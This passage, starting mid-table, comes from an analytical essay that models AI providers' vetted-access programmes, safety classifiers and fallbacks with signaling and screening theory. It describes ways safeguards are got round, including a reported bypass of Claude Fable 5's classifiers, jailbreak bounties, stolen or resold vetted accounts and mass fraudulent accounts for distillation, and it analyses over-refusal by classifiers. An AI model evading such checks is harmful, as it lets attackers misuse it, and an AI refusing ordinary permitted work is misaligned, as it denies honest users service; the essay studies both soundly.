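| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | No fixed time |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Two days |
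| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | None |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026 to add the key. It doesn't offer the programme in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a failed verification. Companies go through a separate review, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI may ask them about their security work and how they plan to use the models.

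OpenAI also considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". In the model, this criterion selects users with a high b. If serving an honest applicant gains the defender 10 instead of 1, its threshold rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, so it can accept much more doubt about a team that protects a hospital network than about a hobbyist. This is sensible for the provider, but it means an honest person can fail the review without seeming suspicious.

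For Anthropic's Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its work, and attests that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Red Team Access requires more evidence, which varies by type of applicant. An established testing firm needs only one item in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, have at least two certified testers, and supply public information about its services, plus a recent client reference, contract or test report. A company's own red team, which attacks its employer's systems with permission, must show evidence of a wider security programme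 and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

These requirements rely on signals that are easy for honest applicants to provide but hard for impostors to fake. A firm that has tested networks for ten years already has the documents, while an impostor would have to build a business or invent one. The requirement for smaller firms is weaker, since a state-backed group could register a company, hire two certified testers who don't know whom they work for, and wait a year. A CVE credit may also be losing value as a signal. Anthropic lets ordinary users look for software vulnerabilities with its Fable 5.1 model, though not develop exploits for them, so finding one now takes less skill than it did.

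A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. If a reviewer wrongly approved 5 percent of a mimic's applications, and each decision were independent, the mimic would have a 64 percent chance of getting in within 20 attempts. The real chance should be much lower when the mimic reapplies under the same name, but that protection disappears if the mimic can change names.

The hardest tier to enter is Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do in the tier below. An earlier version of the page, from October 2026, gave reasons an organisation might not get access at all. Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. It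 also considered whether a government could compel an organisation to share its access. In both cases, the applicant might be honest and the mimic might be a customer or official who never applied.

### One request at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows responses to the same prompts at different levels of access. One prompt asked for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability. For an ordinary user, GPT‑5.5 either flagged the chat as a possible risk or declined to write the exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system had the affected version. For a vetted user, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

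In the next prompt, the user asked to run the exploit against a live system. Vetted access was not enough for that, and GPT-5.5 offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a smaller group could use at the time, built the attack and tested it on a local practice server. OpenAI explained that it had mainly trained this model to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

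The user's words stayed the same while the answer changed, which is how a system should behave if it gives no weight to cheap talk. But nothing in the published prompt establishes who owns the live system. The credential shows that the request comes from a vetted professional, but the model still has to assume that the user has permission for this target. OpenAI seems aware of this gap, since it writes that broader access will require more confidence in who the user is, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check covers the first. Proof of control over the target, such as a code placed on a website, would help with the other two.

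Since May, the access requirements have changed with the models. As of late November, OpenAI relaxes refusals for Daybreak Blue users on GPT-6 Sol but not on the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Daybreak Red. A third model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval even for Daybreak Red users. A credential that was enough for one generation of models may therefore not be enough for the next. This fits the theory, because a more capable model can raise both v_M and h.

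### What stays blocked, and what the companies keep

Vetted users are still subject to other safeguards. OpenAI said in May 2026 that it would continue to block them from stealing login details, deploying malware and breaking into third parties' systems, among other things. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference and mass destruction of data in every tier, as well as any request with a stated malicious purpose. By default, neither company lets users pass their access on to customers. Anthropic accepts applications from firms that want to use Claude on a client's behalf, but it approves each service separately, and the client may not prompt the model.

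Anthropic requires everyone in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, except organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models. At OpenAI, approval does not affect whether a customer has a zero-data-retention arrangement. For GPT-6 Cyber, customers with such an arrangement must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

Vetting happens once, but a user's intentions can change later, so records still matter. Verified accounts also make the records more useful, because a mimic who needs a new identity for each account can't easily spread requests over many of them.

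### Programmes for biology

The programmes for life scientists are smaller. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, and that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use its Opus models. Anthropic and the US government set up the Life Sciences Verification Program to give vetted professionals access to the more powerful Mythos models, and it had enrolled its first participants by that month. Approval under the separate Cyber Verification Program doesn't remove the biology safeguards.

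OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause high friction for legitimate researchers.

The difference in scale makes sense if the possible harm is much greater. When h is 999,999, one mimic per 10,000 vetted users is about a hundred times the acceptable threshold, and no ID check or certificate could support the confidence needed to meet it. Picking institutions whose work is especially valuable helps, since a b of 1,000 would raise the threshold from one in a million to about one in a thousand. An institution can also supervise its staff, restrict who uses the model and investigate when something goes wrong, none of which an independent researcher can offer, however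 honest they are.

### How vetted accounts reach the wrong people

A credential belongs to a person or an organisation, but the AI system receives requests from an account. Anyone who controls a vetted account gets the benefit of the vetting, so a mimic who can't pass the check can try to gain control of an account whose owner has passed it.

One way to use someone else's account is to steal a session. After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a token that keeps the user logged in. Malware that copies the token can let an attacker use the account without a password. Software usually connects with an API key, which works like a password, and thieves who find one in badly protected code can use it from anywhere. In the case Anthropic described in September, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks.

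Cloud accounts create a similar problem. Approved customers can link accounts at Amazon, Google or Microsoft to Anthropic's programme and switch on their tier there, so an intruder who takes over a linked account may get its access. Anthropic has responded by restricting API keys. Red Team and Specialized Access already require customers to turn them off, and Defense Access limits each key to seven days until December 15, 2026, when it will stop allowing them too. A seven-day limit would have cut the three-week theft to a week at most, and to three or four days on average if the thief was equally likely to steal the key at any point in its life. But a thief who still had access to the victim's computers could take the next key.

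Other account holders sell their access. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* noted that some attackers were using illicitly resold access to models. Resale is awkward for the defender because the original holder may be who they say they are. OpenAI forbids vetted users to resell or relay their access, but the rule changes behaviour only if the company can detect violations. The signal costs the buyer whatever the account sells for, regardless of how hard the original check was to pass.

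Attackers can also open accounts in bulk. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models, a technique called distillation. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid the distillation traffic among requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic said it had since tightened verification for security research programmes and other routes that fraudsters had often used.

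At $2 each, checking the ID of 24,000 account holders would have cost about $48,000, or 0.3 cents per exchange. A company that trains large AI models could easily afford that. Finding 24,000 different people with genuine documents and live faces would be much harder. ID checks therefore limit mass fraud mainly because it is hard to obtain so many identities, and they protect less against an attacker who needs only one.

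### What a hardware key can fix

A physical security key addresses part of this problem. It stores a secret that never leaves the device. When the user logs in, the website sends a fresh challenge, and the key signs it in a way that works only for that website's address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use on the real one. OpenAI requires a secret that can't be copied, so it doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager, and it checks the key's model when the user registers the key.

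OpenAI pairs the key with Advanced Account Security, a setting that it says disables passwords, makes account recovery stricter and reduces exposure from compromised sessions. Users who lose their login methods need a previously saved recovery key and must wait 48 hours, and support staff can't bypass the process. This blocks another kind of cheap talk, in which an attacker phones the help desk and pretends to be a locked-out customer. However, an honest user who loses both the login methods and the recovery key may lose the account permanently.

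The key checks the user only at login. Malware on the user's computer can still act through an open session, so Anthropic also requires Red Team customers to use devices the organisation controls and to restrict outgoing network connections. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from approved network addresses. The provider can easily enforce some of these controls, but others, such as background checks on staff, rely on the customer's own attestation, which reintroduces some of the weakness of an unverified claim.

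A hardware key also doesn't stop a reseller who logs in normally and forwards other people's requests, or a vetted insider. For example, an employee of an approved testing firm who decides to break into a client's network outside the agreed test would have a real identity, a real certification and their own key. The extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed to have earned rewards for reporting security flaws, and might have had better evidence of honest work than many honest applicants.

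The provider's check can fail too. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, whose owners had to reapply. It apologised but didn't promise to restore anyone's access.

### When attackers can enrol

If attackers can steal, buy or earn a credential, a vetted access programme could make things worse, because they would know how to get lighter treatment. Airport security has the same problem with trusted-traveler programmes, in which passengers agree to a background check in exchange for less screening. Brian Jackson, Edward Chan and Tom LaTourrette of the research organisation RAND studied this problem in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program in the Presence of Attempted Attacker Exploitation and Compromise* (2012). In their model, screeners who spend less time on trusted travellers can spend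 more on everybody else, while attackers try to join the trusted group. They found that these attempts reduce the programme's maximum security benefit but don't always eliminate it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each unit of screening halves an attacker's chance of getting through, and every passenger gets one unit. The airport then catches 50 percent of attackers. Now suppose half the passengers join a trusted group and get 0.4 units each, which leaves 1.6 units for each of the others. Screening then catches 24 percent of attackers in the trusted group and 67 percent of those outside it.

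If no attackers get into the trusted group, the airport catches 67 percent of them, compared with 50 percent without the programme. If all attackers apply and the background check rejects 70 percent of them, the airport catches about 54 percent. If the check rejects only half, the airport catches about 46 percent and would do better without the programme. The programme breaks even when about 40 percent of attackers get into the trusted group.

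A small programme can also do harm more easily, because it frees few screening resources but still gives attackers the same gap to exploit. If only a tenth of passengers join, everyone else gets barely more screening than before, and the airport catches 52 percent of attackers outside the programme. The programme then does harm once about 8 percent of attackers get into it.

This example assumes that a rejected attacker can join the ordinary queue. In practice, applying may be risky for an attacker because it gives investigators a name and documents to look into. The example also leaves out people who join honestly and decide to attack later, whose background checks would have found nothing.

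An AI provider can use the same trade. Human reviewers' attention and honest users' patience are scarce, and the provider can use less of both on people it has vetted. It can also keep watching them, much as an airport still puts trusted travellers through some screening. But the trade changes how the provider should treat everyone else. Suppose 700 of 980 honest users and 5 of 20 mimics pass the check. Mimics make up 0.7 percent of the vetted group, so the provider can serve it. Among the other 295 people, the share of mimics rises from 2 percent to about 5 percent, so the 280 honest users who couldn't or wouldn't enrol look more suspicious than they did before the programme began.

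## What screening costs honest users

A vetting programme burdens honest users whether or not they join. The model can quantify the smallest burden honest users must bear to send a signal that deters every mimic.

### The price of separation

Mimics copy any signal smaller than v_M/k_M. An honest user pays k_H per unit, so the least each of them can pay for a separating signal, called C here, is

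C = v_M·k_H/k_M.

In the running example, C is 100 × 2/30 = 6.67, or two thirds of the 10 that service is worth.

This formula doesn't include the share of mimics. If one sender in 50 is a mimic, the 49 honest users lose a total of 327 to prevent a loss of 99. Their total rises to about 66,700 if one sender in 10,000 is a mimic, while the loss prevented is still 99.

The burden on honest users, C, depends on the attackers' situation. If forged references become easier to get and k_M falls from 30 to 24, C rises to 8.33 for every honest user, even though nothing about honest users has changed. If a more capable model raises v_M to 150 while v_H stays at 10, C also reaches 10, so honest users gain nothing from being served.

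To compare this with serving everybody, suppose that all payoffs are in the same unit, such as dollars, so that it makes sense to add them up. The next table does so for 1,000 senders. It leaves out what mimics gain, as most people would leave out a burglar's gain from a burglary. (If mimics' gains counted, each one's 100 would outweigh the loss of 99, and keeping them out would never be worthwhile.)

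| Share of mimics | Policy | Honest users | Defender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Serve everyone | 9,950 | 500 | 10,450 |
| 0.5% | Require the signal | 3,317 | 995 | 4,312 |
| 2% | Serve everyone | 9,800 | −1,000 | 8,800 |
| 2% | Require the signal | 3,267 | 980 | 4,247 |
| 10% | Serve everyone | 9,000 | −9,000 | 0 |
| 10% | Require the signal | 3,000 | 900 | 3,900 |

Requiring the signal gives the higher total only if the harm it prevents exceeds what honest users pay:

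ph > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(C + h).

With these numbers, the threshold is 6.67/105.67, or about 6.3 percent, but the defender stops serving everyone at 1 percent. Between those two rates, it either refuses everybody or asks for a signal, and both choices leave honest users and the defender with less in total than serving everyone would.

The defender stops serving too early because it weighs only its own gain of 1 against its loss of 99 and leaves out the 10 that an honest user gets from the service. If it counted the full 11 and could only serve or refuse everyone, it would keep serving until mimics reached 10 percent.

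A defender that sets the terms may require the signal even below 1 percent. At 0.5 percent, requiring it raises the defender's gain from 500 to 995, while honest users lose about 6,630. The defender's main reason not to require it is that honest users may go to a competitor.

A defender can also screen too little, because most of the harm from a serious attack falls on its victims and the company may not bear all of it. If the full harm is 999 per mimic and the defender bears only 99, screening is worthwhile for society once mimics reach about 0.7 percent, but the defender serves everyone until they reach 1 percent. So the model shows that AI companies have a reason to screen too much when the harm is moderate and honest users value the service highly, not that they screen too much in general.

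The 6.67 may be either a transfer or a net loss. If an honest user pays it as a fee, the provider receives the money and the total doesn't change. An afternoon spent collecting references is a net loss, because nobody else benefits from the user's time. A flat fee avoids this loss, but it can't separate the two types when mimics value access more than honest users do.

Finally, k_H varies among honest users. Suppose a freelance security tester with no employer to vouch for them has a k_H of 4 instead of 2. The signal would take 13.3 from their payoff, more than the 10 at stake, so they give up and lose the whole 10. In the running example, this happens to every honest user whose k_H is above 3, and the defender can't tell them from the mimics it meant to deter.

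### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study these losses under the name *strategic classification*, which comes from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. In one of the paper's examples, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting pupils by the number of books at home, parents will buy books.

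In their model, an institution first publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people according to their features. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost of c(x, x′), and does so if acceptance is worth more than that cost. The change affects only how the person looks, not whether they are qualified. The institution picks the rule that classifies the most people correctly after everyone has responded. Hardt and colleagues showed that the institution can learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently when the costs have a fairly simple form, but that the problem is computationally intractable for general costs.

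Suppose people have scores from 0 to 100, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and each point a person adds to their score reduces their payoff by 0.1, so nobody will add more than 10 points. If the institution accepts everybody who shows a 50, people with true scores from 40 to 50 will raise their scores to 50 and get in. If it requires 60 instead, only people with true scores of 50 or more will find it worthwhile to reach 60, and every decision will be correct.

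But qualified people with scores between 50 and 60 now have to spend something to gain points they didn't need before. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt, 2019) calls this the *social burden* and defines it as the least a qualified person must spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. In the example, if qualified people's scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100, a fifth of them spend 0.5 on average and the rest spend nothing, so the burden is 0.1. It was zero when the standard was 50.

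Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds generally in their model. As the institution raises its threshold to counter gaming, its accuracy improves up to a point, but the burden on qualified people never falls. They also looked at FICO credit scores, which American lenders use, and found that a stricter threshold burdened creditworthy Black borrowers more than creditworthy white ones.

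Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan examined such differences in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019). They assume that one group can improve its apparent features more easily than another, and that the institution has to apply the same standard to both. Suppose members of a smaller, richer group face a cost of only 0.05 per point, so they can add up to 20. A standard of 60 admits members of that group with true scores as low as 40. A standard of 70 sorts that group correctly but shuts out members of the other group with scores between 50 and 60. A standard of 65 admits some unqualified members of the richer group and shuts out some qualified members of the other, which is the pattern Hu and colleagues found.

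They showed that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the institution sets the standard at 60 because the disadvantaged group is much larger, and a subsidy then halves that group's cost to 0.05 per point. Everyone can now add 20 points, so the institution raises the standard to 70. A disadvantaged applicant with a true score of 60, who used to get in at no cost, now incurs a cost of 0.5. The burden on qualified members of that group doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and the richer group is also worse off. The institution gains because it no longer makes mistakes.

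If a provider helps small firms through its vetting and then asks everyone for more evidence, it could set off the same process. It could avoid this by helping only in ways that don't help mimics, such as accepting a document that honest freelancers already have.

Later work has qualified some of these results. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2019) point out that effort isn't always wasted. A student can raise a grade by cheating or by studying, and a well-designed rule can favour studying. Similarly, a firm that must adopt hardware keys to get vetted access also becomes harder to hack, so part of its effort is useful.

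In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Meena Jagadeesan, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt questioned the assumption that everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly. They showed that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, this assumption leads the institution to choose the rule with the highest social burden. An institution that expects perfect gaming requires the full extra 10 points from everybody, even though many unqualified people might never have tried to game the rule. Sagi Levanon and Nir Rosenfeld's *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) lets the institution include the burden in what it minimises when training the classifier. This gives the defender a technical way to count the honest user's 10, but the defender must still be willing to count it.

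### Charging for email

Proof-of-work, a proposal to stop junk email, shows how the burden on honest users can defeat a scheme that seems sound in theory. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that the sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle before sending each message. The puzzle would depend on the message and its recipient, so that nobody could reuse a solution, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. A few seconds of computing wouldn't bother someone writing to a friend, but they would add up to a serious burden for someone writing to ten million strangers.

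The scheme needs no identity checks and no judgment about a message's content. Its weakness is that everyone must do the same work to solve the puzzle. This means k_M is no higher than k_H, so the scheme can work only if a message is worth less to a spammer than to an honest sender.

That seems true for a personal letter. But in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be, first by asking what would make spam unprofitable and then by asking how much spam criminals could send from hijacked computers. Both methods gave similar levels of difficulty. Comparing these with records from a large internet provider, they found that at those levels a significant number of legitimate senders could not have kept up their normal volume of email.

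Suppose a computer costs 50 cents a day to run and a spammer earns a tenth of a cent per message. To make spam unprofitable, the puzzles have to limit each computer to 500 messages a day, so each puzzle must take about 173 seconds. Someone who sends 30 emails a day can tolerate that delay, but a charity with 10,000 newsletter subscribers would need 20 days to send one issue from a single computer.

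The 173-second figure also depends on spammers paying for their computers. A criminal with a million hijacked machines pays almost nothing for them and could still send 500 million messages a day. Cutting that to 50 million would require puzzles that take nearly half an hour each, which would limit an honest sender with one computer to 50 emails a day.

Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 with *Proof of Work can Work*. They accepted that requiring the same work from every sender fails, and proposed using reputation to set each puzzle's difficulty. Senders with a good record would get easy puzzles, and unknown senders or those with a bad record would get hard ones. If the charity's puzzles take one second each, its newsletter goes out in under three hours, while a new machine still needs 173 seconds per message.

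This makes the scheme depend on reputation. A hijacked computer inherits its owner's good record, and with one-second puzzles it could send 86,400 messages a day instead of 500. If its reputation collapses within an hour, it can send at most 3,600 messages before the puzzles get harder. Liu and Camp's reply is therefore convincing only if recipients notice abuse quickly. Newcomers must still solve the harder puzzles until they have a record.

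### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

AI providers mostly screen with classifiers, which don't require honest users to do anything in advance. Honest users' losses come from the classifier's mistakes. If it wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of honest requests, the average loss is 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 per request, far below the 6.67 for a separating signal. But nearly all of that loss falls on people whose work resembles an attack.

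Anthropic has written about this trade-off for Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. When the model's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

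Much of the burden on honest users was intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block some requests that the company knows are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", a user who gets around the classifiers in a small way will usually reach only these harmless requests rather than dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

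Anthropic also sorted security work into four groups. It meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing and developing exploits. Professionals do the second kind of work every day, and Anthropic wrote that only the context (who is doing it and with what authorisation) separates them from criminals. "Low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems, made up much of the margin, and Anthropic blocked a large fraction of it. The last group was ordinary defensive work, such as debugging and patching, which the classifiers sometimes blocked by mistake.

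A fallback is a milder penalty than a refusal, and this changes the provider's incentives. Suppose the weaker model's answer is worth 7 to an honest user instead of 10 and is useless to a mimic, and the provider still receives its full payoff of 1. If everyone's payoffs are counted, the fallback is worthwhile only when more than about 2.9 percent of the people sending such requests are mimics. The provider loses nothing by using the fallback, so it would choose it whenever there was any risk.

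In practice, the provider can lose customers who are annoyed by screening. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Axios reported that the interventions were a major source of criticism from developers.

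The benefit to honest users is harder to measure. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. Outsiders did try, for more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty programme, and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

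Anthropic also argues that it would have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months without the safeguards, so the safeguards should be compared with having no access to Fable 5. This is consistent with the signaling game, in which screening is better for honest users than a blanket refusal and worse than open access. Whether the safeguards helped or hurt honest users therefore depends on whether Anthropic would otherwise have withheld Fable 5 or released it without screening.

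### The June classifier

Three days after Fable 5 launched, honest users lost access along with everyone else. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government put export controls on the model, which barred Anthropic from serving foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for all users, including Americans, until July 1.

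To fix the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

The harm prevented was probably small. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. An attacker refused by Fable 5 could have used one of those models instead. In the signaling game, h should count only the harm that a refusal prevents. By that measure, the new classifier made many programmers' work a little worse and prevented almost no harm.

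Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but its decision made sense for the company even if its account is right. The reported bypass had cost it nearly three weeks of sales of its best public model. A provider's h includes its losses from how regulators, journalists and customers react to an incident, and these can be far larger than the harm to victims.

### Fewer fallbacks, and for whom

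Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that rewritten rules and a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and clinicians could get more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

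Anthropic repeated the 85 percent figure in September, but applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If all biology fallbacks fell by 85 percent, at least 85 percent of those at launch were for questions Anthropic no longer thinks it needs to block. If the drop applied only to harmless elementary requests, the total may have fallen by much less. Either way, a doctor whose sessions fell back 40 percent of the time might now see that happen 6 percent of the time, while a virologist who always got the weaker model would notice no change.

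The September figure for security is also ambiguous. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60 percent fewer false positives in one place, and in another, about 60 percent fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, so requests that had been correctly blocked became allowed. This benefits defenders, but it doesn't mean the classifier became 60 percent better at telling attackers from honest users.

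Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a test on traffic from earlier models, in which another language model picked out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did. Anthropic said it kept a wider margin because the new model is better at hacking. Honest users of the strongest model therefore face the most false alarms, as the theory predicts when h rises.

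One benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the remaining safeguards hinder honest users. Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 55.8 percent. On tasks that triggered the cybersecurity safeguards, Opus 4.8 did the work. Some of the five-point gap may be chance, but any part the safeguards caused is a loss to honest work, because the people who set such tasks aren't attackers.

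According to the notes to Anthropic's results, an intervention counted as a zero on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and for Fable 5 also on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. In all other cases, the weaker model's answer counted. Choosing between these scoring methods means judging how much an honest user loses in a fallback. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, published Fable 5's scores both ways.

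### What session averages hide

Even if fallbacks occur in less than 5 percent of sessions, they can be concentrated among a small group of users. Suppose security and biology professionals account for 3 percent of sessions and trigger a fallback in every one, while everyone else triggers one in 1 percent of theirs. The overall rate is then about 4 percent, but the people who most need expert help in those fields never get a full session with the best model.

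Early tests suggest that Fable 5's safeguards affected some subjects much more than others at launch. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8 percent of tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained in a post reprinted by SC Media that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related," and gave reading a blog post as an example. The security veteran Matt Suiche found that even asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

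Such complaints can't establish a rate, because people don't post about requests that go through. The same is true of the more than 30 reports about the earlier Opus 4.7 that users filed on GitHub in April 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* adds that some of those users had already gone to the trouble of signaling honest intent by getting an approved exemption for security work. They still didn't get the service, because the system failed to recognise the exemption when they connected through their own software.

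A fallback rate per session can look much worse than the same classifier's rate per request. If each request had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a fallback, a session of 50 requests would have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one. The rate per session also may not show how long the effect lasts. Anthropic explains that in the Claude apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback until the user switches back, and the original request may then set off the safeguards again. Anthropic advises users to edit the earlier message, but a mimic can do that just as easily.

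Careful wording doesn't always help honest users. Anthropic says the checks for Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. An analyst who uploads a criminal's malware to study it could trigger fallbacks constantly.

These problems make it hard to compare providers. SecureBio's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol implies a false-positive rate of about 1 percent on safe biology prompts, compared with nearly 100 percent in Vals AI's test of Fable 5 on biology questions at launch. But the two testers used different questions, and the OpenAI model failed to refuse a third of SecureBio's high-risk prompts. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Those filters look for a narrow range of weapons-related content, and the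 figure is per request, so it is a poor guide to how often Fable would block a virologist during a day's work. A more useful measure would be the share of honest requests blocked within each profession, alongside the share of attacks that got through.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 and kept strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, these safeguards still send many queries in both fields to less capable models, and teams whose legitimate work suffers are invited to apply for verification. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that the company had recently expanded its verification programmes. Honest professionals can therefore either put up with false positives or take the trouble to get verified.

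Some users will choose neither and leave. In the example with a 4 percent average, if half of the professionals' sessions move to another provider, the average falls to 2.5 percent, and the classifier appears to have improved even though it makes the same mistakes as before.

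## Committing to a randomized policy: the Stackelberg model

A defender can spare most honest users a burdensome check by checking only some requests, chosen at random. This works if mimics know how likely a check is and believe that the defender will keep to that rate. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower observes it and responds. The leader may commit to a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each action and then draws the action at random.

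Much of the theory grew out of work for police and other security forces. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, in *Security Applications*, explain that the model suits this work because terrorist groups plan for a long time and watch security arrangements before they act. A mimic can study an AI system similarly, by sending requests and seeing which ones it grants.

### A game with two targets

Suppose a defender can guard only one of two targets, and an attacker picks one to attack. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

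| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard target 1 | 4, −3 | −1, 1 |
| Guard target 2 | −5, 5 | 2, −1 |

If the defender always guards target 1, the attacker attacks target 2 and the defender gets −1. If the defender always guards target 2, the attacker attacks target 1 and the defender gets −5. The best fixed choice therefore yields −1.

Now let the defender guard target 1 with probability x. The attacker expects

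The expected payoff is −3x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 8x from target 1 and x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 from target 2.

Target 1 is at least as attractive as target 2 if x is 0.6 or less. In that range the attacker chooses target 1, and the defender gets 4x − 5(1 − x) = 9x − 5, which rises with x to 0.4 at x = 0.6. Above 0.6, the attacker switches to target 2 and the defender gets 2 − 3x, which is less than 0.2. So the defender's best commitment is to guard target 1 with probability 0.6, for a payoff of 0.4.

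The defender has to be bound by its policy because it will be tempted to deviate. Once it expects an attack on target 1, it would rather guard target 1 every time and get a payoff of 4. An attacker who foresees this will attack target 2.

The attacker also mustn't find out where the guard is on a given night. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that committing to a mixed strategy differs from choosing at random which fixed action to commit to, since in the second case the follower sees the result of the draw. If the attacker saw the draw in the example, the defender would get −1 on 60 percent of nights and −5 on the rest, an average of −2.6, which is worse than it would do by guarding target 1 every night.

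### When the attacker has no preference

At a probability of 0.6, both targets are worth 0.2 to the attacker. The defender's 0.4 depends on the assumption that the attacker then picks target 1. If it picks target 2, the defender gets only 0.2.

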